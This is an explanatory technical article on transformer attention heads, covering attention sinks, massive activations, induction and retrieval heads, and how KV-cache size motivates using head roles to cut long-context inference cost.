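# Attention sinks, retrieval heads and the use of attention-head roles to cut inference cost

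## What does an attention head do, and why are long inputs costly?

An attention head is a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words of a text to later ones. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them, and training gives them different roles. Many put most of their weight on the first token of the input, apparently to no effect. A token that draws weight in this way is called an *attention sink*. A small number of heads, called *retrieval heads*, fetch details from far back in the text. These roles affect how much memory the model needs. It stores data about every past token for its heads, and on a long input this data can take up more memory than the model itself. If a head works nearly as well with a small part of its data, an engineer can delete the rest.

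### Tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's open Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and that a token averages 3.94 characters of English. Xiao, Tang and colleagues estimate in *DuoAttention* (2024) that the Harry Potter series is roughly a million tokens long.

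The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only in the attention block.

Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They also showed that the heads within a layer act independently, each adding its own output to the stream. A head with an output close to zero therefore leaves the stream almost unchanged, which makes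 it a no-op for that token. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Queries, keys and values

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. In Llama-3-8B each has 128 numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. For token $i$, with vectors of length $d$:

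$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the scores would grow with the number of entries in the vectors and make training harder. One more matrix maps $o_i$ back to 4,096 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream.

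The softmax produces weights that are always positive and sum to one, and much of the later research depends on this property. Suppose three tokens score 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If they score −8, −9 and −10 instead, the weights are the same, because only the differences between scores count. A head therefore has to distribute a total weight of one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this constraint as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks.

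The sums above run only over $j \le i$, the current token and those before it, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into weights of zero. This method, called causal masking, means that the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to the first. It also means that later text never changes a past token's keys and values, so the model can compute them once and keep them.

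### The KV cache and its size

A model generates an answer in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. Producing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the model stores them in memory called the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

The original transformer gave every head its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed in *GQA* (2023), several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 KV heads, so four query heads share each one. Ainslie and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, an older Google model. They averaged the key and value matrices within each group of heads, then trained the result for another 5%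 of its original training steps. With 8 KV heads, the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score over seven summarisation, translation and question-answering datasets fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. A single KV head for all the query heads was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, but scored 46.6. The outputs in these tests were at most 512 tokens long, and Ainslie and colleagues warned that their measure of summary quality was flawed. Most modern language models now use grouped-query attention, according to *HydraHead* (2026).

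Grouped-query attention also limits which stored tokens an engineer can delete. In Llama-3-8B, four query heads share each stored set of keys and values, so deleting a token from that set is safe only if none of the four relies on it.

The size of the cache follows from the layout of the model. In *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), Li, Wang and Chen give it as

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{KV heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

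where the 2 stands for keys plus values. For Llama-3-8B with two bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A context of 1,048,576 tokens, which one extended version of the model accepts, takes about 137 GB. Xiao and colleagues, who give the same figure, point out that this exceeds the 80 GB of a single large GPU. The model's own weights take only about 16 GB at the same precision. With a separate KV head for every query head, the cache would be four times larger, around 550 GB.

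Each KV head uses 512 bytes per token, or about 537 MB at the full million tokens, and the model has 256 KV heads.

### Memory held, memory read and computation

A longer input requires more memory for the cache, more memory traffic and more computation, which grow at different rates. Memory traffic increases because the processor has to read the whole cache, along with the model's weights, to produce each token. Computation in prefill grows with the square of the input's length, because the model compares each token's query with the key of every token before it. The table gives all three for Llama-3-8B, assuming a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second, in the middle of the range of 1 to 5 that Li and colleagues give for current GPUs.

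| Tokens in context | Cache held | Time to read it, per generated token | Query–key pairs per head in prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.1 GB | 0.4 ms | 34 million |
| 131,072 | 17 GB | 5.7 ms | 8.6 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 137 GB | 46 ms | 550 billion |

From the top row to the bottom row, the text length, cache and reading time all grow 128-fold, while the number of pairs grows more than 16,000-fold. This hardly matters for short texts, because the matrix multiplications outside attention account for most of the computation. Attention requires more computation than those multiplications only when the context is very long, according to *Block Transformer* (2024).

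The amount of data read from the cache adds up over a long answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that receives a 128K-token prompt and generates 32K more tokens. The cache never exceeds about 54 GB, but over the whole answer the processor reads roughly 1.6 petabytes of keys and values, nearly 30,000 times the cache's maximum size.

Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, because prefill uses each piece of data for many tokens at once. Decoding does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory bandwidth limits it instead. Hardware trends make decoding's bottleneck worse. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

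This split varies with prompt length and the number of users served at once. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised chips, found that very short and very long prompts both push prefill towards the memory limit, and that decoding for many users at once shifts towards the arithmetic limit. Users served together share each read of the model's weights. But each user's text has its own cache, so attention during decoding stays limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

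A method can reduce computation, memory use or memory traffic without reducing all three. Grouped-query attention and storing each number with fewer bits both shrink the cache and the traffic, but every query head still computes its own scores. Some methods keep the whole cache and read only a selected part of it at each step, which reduces traffic but not memory use. Eviction, which permanently deletes cached keys and values, reduces both during decoding. But if it happens only after prefill, the model has already done all the quadratic work, and memory use may already have peaked.

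### Early evidence that heads specialise

Researchers noticed that heads have distinct roles well before anyone used those roles to save memory. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined the 144 heads of BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in missing words. BERT has no causal mask. When they ran it on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. If attention were spread evenly, the separator would have received about 1/64 of it.

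A possible reason came from one head that linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the best rule based on fixed distance. The same head attended mostly to the separator from words that were not nouns. Clark and colleagues guessed that the separator served as a no-op, a place for attention to go when the head's function did not apply. At the separator itself, heads put more than 90% of their attention on separators and so gathered almost nothing from the passage. This counted against a rival explanation they considered, that the separator gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to use. Gradients also showed that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator barely affected the model's predictions. That is good evidence that the attention did little, though gradients don't measure what would happen if the separator were missing.

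The second example is the induction head, found in models that generate text. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small two-layer models, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied them in 34 transformers for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

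The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream, so the vector at "sat" now includes the information that the previous token was "cat". In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second "cat" matches keys with this information, so the head attends to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Models with a single layer never form induction heads. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that each key could also include the previous token's key, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

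Olsson and colleagues masked the heads to test whether they cause this ability. Masking a head, also called ablation or knocking out, means running the trained model with that head's output switched off and measuring what gets worse. It is unrelated to the causal mask. In small models without feed-forward blocks, masking the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit of earlier text. For the largest models, they had only correlations. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later strengthened the evidence by showing that masking just 1% of the induction heads substantially reduced a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

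Attention heads' roles are less distinct than their names suggest. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order, starting with those that scored lowest for copying. The model's ability to copy declined almost linearly from the first removals, so even the low-scoring heads had contributed to it.

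### Perplexity and the needle-in-a-haystack test

Perplexity is the most common general measure of what a model loses when its cache is cut down, and lower values are better. It is $e$ raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next token. *Keyless Attention* (2026), for instance, lists a model with an average loss of 3.5180 and a perplexity of 33.71, which is $e^{3.5180}$ up to rounding. That model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens.

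Perplexity is a poor test of whether a model has lost information from earlier in its input. Xiao and colleagues observe that nearby words are enough to predict most tokens, and perplexity averages over all tokens, so the few that depend on distant text have little effect on it. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a distant detail, and that cutting the model's memory lowers that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. The model has lost the detail for practical purposes, yet its perplexity rises by only 0.7%.

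The needle-in-a-haystack test checks for this kind of failure. In the usual version, based on a 2023 test by Kamradt, the haystack is a set of Paul Graham's essays, and the needle is a sentence recommending a sandwich in a San Francisco park. The tester then asks the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. Varying the length of the text and the needle's position in it, as *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) does, shows where recall fails. The set-up also affects the difficulty. For example, *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) includes an easy mode that places the question itself next to the needle.

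Early long-context models did badly on this test. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites 27% recall for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in 2023 and 100% across a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The test therefore no longer separates strong models with a full cache, but it can still reveal weaknesses in methods that discard part of the earlier text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), full attention far outperformed every alternative that used less compute, including the paper's own method. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the needle is unrelated to the text around it and therefore easy to pick out. A model with a reduced cache may find the needle and still miss a clause in a contract full of similar clauses.

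## What is an attention sink, and how does a network produce one?

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content. It is usually the first token of the input. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there, but an ordinary word in that position also becomes a sink.

A sink usually has three signs: many heads give it a large weight, its value vectors are short, and its vector in the residual stream is far longer than those of other tokens. Because its value vectors are short, even a large weight on the sink adds little to a head's output, making the head nearly a no-op. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports all three signs in Llama-3-8B, and the same long vector and short keys and values in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B.

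A normalisation step between the residual stream and the heads explains how a sink token can have a very long residual-stream vector but a short key and value, and still attract attention. Without that step, a very long vector might be expected to give long keys and values, since heads compute both from the residual stream, and a short key seems poorly suited to attracting attention.

### The sink rate

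A large model has too many heads to inspect by eye, so Gu and colleagues defined a single number, the sink rate. For each head, they average the weight that all tokens of a text give to the first token. The sink rate is the share of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads:

$$a^{(l,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[a^{(l,h)} > \varepsilon\right]$$

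Here $\alpha^{(l,h)}_{i1}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token 1 in head $h$ of layer $l$, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The same formula works for any other position if the average includes only the tokens that can attend to it.

There is no principled way to set the threshold. Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it is strict and because the rate then depends relatively little on text length. At higher thresholds, the rate falls more steeply as texts get longer. Since length still has some effect at 0.3, they also fixed it at 64 tokens.

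Text length affects sink rates partly through arithmetic, because the earliest tokens have few others to attend to. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average weight of 0.07 in a text of 64 tokens, but 0.34 in a text of 8 tokens, which would be high enough to count as a sink. Sink rates are comparable only if they are measured with the same threshold and text length.

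The sink rate also counts heads without weighting them by how much attention they give the sink. A head that gives it an average of 0.31 counts as much as one that gives it 0.99, although the first head places more than two thirds of its weight on other tokens. So a sink rate of 99% does not mean that 99% of the heads do nothing.

### Natural, random and repeated text

Gu and colleagues tested whether the first token attracts attention through its meaning by comparing natural text with random sequences of tokens and with a single random token repeated 64 times. If meaning were the cause, the sink should weaken in the meaningless text.

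| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B Base | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0.0% |

The rate is lower on random text, most of all in Mistral-7B, but still high. It was similar across 17 kinds of text, from patents to emails. Training to follow instructions changed the rate little in the Llama models but lowered it from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral-7B. Small models also have sinks, including one with 14 million parameters.

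Filling the input with one repeated token removes the sink in three of the four models, and Gu and colleagues proved why. Llama and Mistral models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position without changing the token vectors, so position affects only the attention weights. When all tokens are the same, they start with equal vectors and therefore equal values. Because the attention weights sum to one, each head outputs that same value however it distributes its attention. Every token receives the same update, the feed-forward block treats them all alike, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the first token never becomes different from the others. All the tokens acquire the long residual vector, and the attention that one sink would have drawn spreads over all of them.

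In a model with no position encoding, each of $t$ repeated tokens gets an attention weight of exactly $1/t$. With rotary encoding the weights can differ, but Gu and colleagues showed that none can exceed $e^{2\xi}/(e^{2\xi}+t-1)$, where $\xi$ is a bound on the length of the query times the length of the key. This maximum falls towards zero as $t$ grows.

The proof does not apply to GPT-2 XL because the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so repeated tokens enter the first layer with different vectors. When Gu and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens in repeated text, the sink rate fell from 62.3% to 1.4% for the first token and reached 57.6% for the fifth. In GPT-2, the sink therefore follows the first position vector. Llama models have no such vectors, so something else must set the first token apart.

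### Massive activations

The long residual vector is long because a very few of its numbers are huge. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called these numbers massive activations, loosely defined as numbers in the residual stream whose size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer. When Llama-2-7B processed a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 numbers met this definition. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

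In Llama-2-7B, each token's vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, whose positions are called channels. Massive activations in this model always occur in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. In Llama-2-13B they appear only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

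To test whether the model depends on these massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B made the perplexity on Wikipedia text infinite and cut the average accuracy on five question sets from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. But when they replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9%. The model depends on the size of these activations, but they hold almost no information about the text. They work like a bias, a constant a network adds regardless of its input.

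The zeroing test shows that a trained model depends on massive activations, but models don't have to develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, which gave the model an explicit bias. It performed as well as a standard one and had no massive activations.

From layer 3 onward in Llama-2-7B, attention heads concentrate on the first token and the first full stop, the two tokens with massive activations. Scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while scores for these two are slightly positive. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a slightly positive score is enough to take most of the weight when the others are negative.

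### How a token becomes a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how attention sinks form in Llama and Qwen models, from the first layers to the attention weights.

It begins with one or two early feed-forward blocks. In these models, a feed-forward block computes two sets of numbers from its input, passes one set through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the two sets together. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Where it changes little, each output is a quadratic function of the input. For the few channels that hold massive activations, a single direction $s$ dominates this function:

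$$y_k \approx \lambda_k \,(s \cdot h)^2$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector as it enters the block, $y_k$ is the output in channel $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is a constant that is exceptionally large in those channels. The affected channels share nearly the same direction $s$, so their outputs grow together in nearly fixed proportions. Doubling the component of $h$ along $s$ quadruples these outputs. A token whose vector has only a small component along $s$ does not produce them.

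The first token matches $s$ because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Every head therefore gives the token's own value a weight of one, so the attention block amounts to multiplication by the same matrix in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this matrix turns the token's vector towards $s$. The token's identity hardly matters, since 127,956 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3-8B's vocabulary develop massive activations when placed first. Most exceptions are rare characters from scripts that seldom appeared in the training data. Full stops and line breaks can match $s$ in the same way later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

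The residual stream then carries the massive activations through the network, because later blocks add values to the affected channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already there. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 creates the massive activations and that of layer 31 removes them.

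Before each attention block, the model normalises every token's vector by dividing it by its length and multiplying it by the square root of the number of channels (a factor of 64 in Llama-2-7B). Suppose a first token has the values 2,600 and 1,500 in two channels and about 0.2 in all others. Normalisation turns the two large values into about 55 and 32, and the rest into about 0.004. An ordinary token with values of about 0.2 throughout ends up with values of about 1. The small values that distinguished the first token as a particular word are now almost zero, so the two large channels make up nearly all of its vector. These channels keep nearly the same proportions in every text, so the heads receive almost the same vector each time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between the vectors of different tokens with massive activations, which means that the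 vectors point in almost the same direction.

A head computes the sink token's key by multiplying this vector by a matrix. Only a few of the vector's channels are non-zero, so only a few rows of the matrix affect the key, and the resulting keys vary along only one or two of the 128 available dimensions. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the sink gets the highest score on almost any text. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys at least as well, so attention depends on the text.

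### Why a short key can win

The dot product of a query and a key depends on their lengths and on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$q \cdot k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\theta$$

A short key reduces the magnitude of the score but cannot change its sign. Suppose a query and the ordinary keys all have length 15, with a cosine of −0.2 between the query and each key. After division by $\sqrt{128}$, each score is about −4. A sink key of length 5 with a cosine of 0.6 scores about +4. With 1,000 ordinary tokens in the context, the sink still receives 74% of the attention. Gu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3-8B, where the product of the query and key lengths was comparatively small for the first token, but the cosine was large enough to outweigh it.

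The normalised vector also helps explain why the sink's keys and values are short. Normalisation gives every token's vector the same length, so the shortening must come from learned parameters applied afterwards. One of these is a scale that multiplies each channel. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token's dominant channel in Llama-2-7B has a value of 1.26 after this scaling. Normalisation alone would give up to 64, so the learned scale shrinks the channel to about a fiftieth.

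### Sinks without massive activations

This sequence describes how existing models produce sinks, but not whether a sink requires massive activations. To test that, Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation and trained new Llama-style models from scratch, each with about seven billion parameters and on 100 billion tokens. Their measure, the sink ratio, uses the same threshold and text length as the sink rate but counts a head if any position in the first half of the text exceeds the threshold, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Gu and colleagues.

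| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each number separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

A second normalisation after each block limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. It cut the largest activation to about a seventh and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. Moving the input normalisation to the queries and keys brought the largest activation below 100, again with little effect on sinks. The model in the last row replaced normalisation with a function that squashes each number separately. Because one huge number can't push the others towards zero under this function, the model could not form sinks through a sparse, constant vector. It still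 formed sinks on the first token, and had the highest sink ratio of the four, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not trace the mechanism in detail.

Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, but they aren't required, and neither is the feed-forward block that amplifies them. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced all feed-forward blocks with more attention, the sink ratio rose to 73.9%, while the largest activation fell to 637 because it had to build up gradually over many layers.

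Head size made a bigger difference. With 8 numbers per key instead of 128, the sink ratio dropped to 4.1%, though perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 11.3. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the drop to short key vectors having too few dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

They obtained an even lower ratio, 1.2%, by leaving the first 2,048 positions of each 4,096-token text out of the training loss. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads to concentrate on nearby words when distant ones aren't useful. This evidence is less direct than it looks, because they measure the ratio on 64-token texts, and these models had never been trained to predict anything in so short a context. The low ratio may partly reflect unfamiliar conditions.

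### When sinks appear in training

A newly initialised model has no sinks. Gu and colleagues tracked how sinks form in small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding vocabulary parameters. They trained each model for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common after that. The final sink rate was 18.2%, far below the 99% of Llama-3-8B.

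Doubling the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters, raised the sink rate to 32.2%, and halving the learning rate lowered the sink rate to 11.2%. Training for twice as many steps at the halved learning rate gave a sink rate of only 16.8%, so slower learning alone does not account for the drop.

Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the sink rate up to a point. Sinks formed even without it, at a rate of 15.2%. At five times the normal strength, the rate rose to 41.1%, but at 50 times, the model learned badly and had almost no sinks. In the 7-billion-parameter models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar pattern at lower strengths, with a sink ratio of 33.8% without weight decay and 46.0% with it. The largest activation fell from 12,275 without weight decay to 3,818 with it, which is further evidence that sinks and massive activations can vary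 separately.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard the sink ratio as a sign of how well training has gone, but the evidence is mixed. Doubling the training data improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5 and raised the ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%. However, when they kept the learning rate constant instead of reducing it over time, the ratio rose to 56.8% while perplexity worsened to 10.7. Gu and colleagues trained one small model with a quarter of the usual learning rate for four times as long. It predicted text better than the standard model, with a loss of 3.67 against 3.73, even though its sink rate was only 6.3%.

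The amount of data also matters. With the same number of steps but only 50 or 100 million different tokens, the sink rate stayed below 1%. These models saw the same text many times and overfitted, meaning they memorised it and got worse on new text. Gu and colleagues argue that the shortage of data, not the overfitting, prevented the sinks. Their evidence does not separate the two well, because overfitting began between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks normally appear.

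Changes to the training text can move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every text with random ones, the sink shifted to the second token. When they put one fixed token in the second or third position of every text, about 69% of heads had their sink there and none had it on the first token. A fixed token apparently makes a better sink than one that varies, regardless of its position.

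The training objective can also move the sink. In ordinary training, the model never has to predict the first token. Gu and colleagues exempted the first five tokens from prediction and changed the mask to treat them as a prefix. The sink then formed on one of the five, but not always the first. In another variant, each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens. Tokens within reach of the start still used the first token as a sink, but later tokens did not use the oldest token in their window as one. This fits the account of how sinks form, since that oldest token had attended to earlier tokens and not only to itself. With small windows, sinks did not form.

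The clearest evidence of what heads use a sink for comes from another experiment, in which Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and fixed its value at zero. Attention to this key adds nothing to the head's output. The sink moved there completely, with 73.3% of heads exceeding the threshold on the extra key and none on the first token, while the loss hardly changed. When they fixed the extra value at a nonzero vector instead, more heads returned to the first token as the vector got longer, and at a length of 20 only 1.5% still used the extra key. Adding an extra value without an extra key did not move the sink. A sink therefore needs a key that takes up attention weight and a value that adds little to the output, as the no-op explanation would predict.

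### Three further accounts from 2026

Three other papers from 2026 trace the process through particular components. They have different starting points, but their findings agree more than their titles suggest.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Each head in this model adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. Every attention score therefore includes the dot product of this bias with the key, which is the same whichever token is attending. If this dot product is large for the first token's key, every token tends to attend to the first token.

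The match arises because the first feed-forward block turns the first position vector into a vector with three very large channels, and the key matrices respond to the bias most strongly in those same channels. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the parts by altering them one at a time on 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code, and measuring the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

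| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large channels | 0.367 |
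| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |

The sink depends almost entirely on the token's position and not at all on the token itself. The last two rows show that the three large channels in particular matter. Removing either the bias or these channels leaves a good part of the sink in place, so they are not the whole mechanism.

Llama models have neither learned position vectors nor query biases. Li, Jiang and colleagues trace the first token's special status in these models to averaging. The first token receives only its own value, while every later token receives a weighted average of several values. Averages vary less than single values, so across many random texts the first token's output from the first attention block varies far more than any other token's.

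Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B by making another token resemble the first. When they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, that token became a sink. It also became a sink when they kept the normal mask and multiplied the difference between its attention output and the average output by a factor. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so lengthening the output vector is not enough. The mask experiment gave the same result in Llama-3-8B.

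The first of these tests is strong evidence that isolation, rather than being first, makes a token a sink in Llama models. It supports the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues equally well, since that account also starts from a token that attends only to itself. High variance explains why the first token stands out, but not, by itself, why nearly every first token points in the one direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. The fixed matrix that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe explains this shared direction.

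Li, Jiang and colleagues also trained 152-million-parameter models that normalise each head's output before it enters the residual stream. Sinks became much weaker, and the average loss over four runs fell from 2.78 to 2.74. The team took this as confirmation that differences in variance cause sinks. But sinks may also have weakened because normalisation made them less useful. If it always restores a head's output to a standard size, the head can no longer produce a near-zero output by attending to a token with a short value vector.

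In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They found that massive activations first appear when a single channel in the input to an early feed-forward block switches them on. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is channel 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that channel and less than 2 in every other channel. When they fed the block random numbers and put the largest in channel 894, the output had massive activations. When they put the largest in either of two other channels, it did not.

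Mao and colleagues also corrected a step in the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who had assumed that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged for tokens with massive activations. When Mao and colleagues compared SiLU's input and output for first tokens in the six models, only Llama-2-7B, the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues had examined most closely, roughly met the assumption. Its cosine similarity was 0.97, compared with 0.23 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mao and colleagues proved that the growth is still quadratic when one input channel is large, because SiLU removes only some of the terms and the rest grow with the square of that channel's value.

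The channel's effect on the sink is less clear. Mao and colleagues overwrote the channel's value for the first token in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average attention to that token in the next layer. Attention fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 when the value was −7.5 or lower, and the massive activations disappeared at strongly negative values. But attention stayed near 0.89 for any value from −2.5 upwards, including zero. A strongly negative value can therefore weaken the sink, but the sink doesn't need the large positive value that the first token normally has. Some of the remaining 0.46 isn't due to the sink, because the first token of a short sentence gets a sizeable share even when attention is spread evenly.

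Where these studies examined the same model, their findings match in detail. In Llama-2-7B, Li, Jiang and colleagues identified neuron 7890 of the early feed-forward block as an amplifier that writes strongly into channel 2533. Mao and colleagues, using a different method, found two neurons, one of which was 7890. Channel 2533 is also one of the two in which Sun, Chen and colleagues had located massive activations in 2024. In all the accounts, an early feed-forward block makes a few channels of the first token very large. In the two accounts that also cover what happens in the attention heads, those for GPT-2 and for variance, keys match a pattern shared by many queries.

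In GPT-2, the first token is marked by its position vector, and its key matches a learned bias. In Llama, the first token is marked by the causal mask, which lets it attend only to itself, and its key matches a direction that the query matrices themselves favour. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, in models without feed-forward blocks and in models without position encodings. They conclude that training can form a sink using whatever components an architecture has, so a modification that disables one component may remove the sink in one model but not in another.

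## Why attend to a token that carries no information?

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for attention sinks. The no-op argument is that a sink lets a head switch off when its output would not be useful. The over-mixing hypothesis is that sinks limit how widely information spreads between tokens, which keeps the tokens' vectors from becoming alike.

### The no-op argument

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add would still add a weighted average of ordinary value vectors, which is only noise. The head avoids this if one token has a key that draws nearly all the weight and a value vector close to zero.

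An average can also come out at zero because its terms cancel, but hardly at all once one token dominates. Suppose a head gives a token $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight, its output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, showed that

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

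If the sink takes 95% of the attention weight, the longest value vector has length 10 and the output has length 0.1, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.63. Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head to output zero for some random vectors and to reproduce the others. In their runs, training produced a token with a near-zero value vector and did not rely on value vectors cancelling each other out. But heavy attention to a sink does not prove that a head is idle, because some sinks in image models have long value vectors and carry information.

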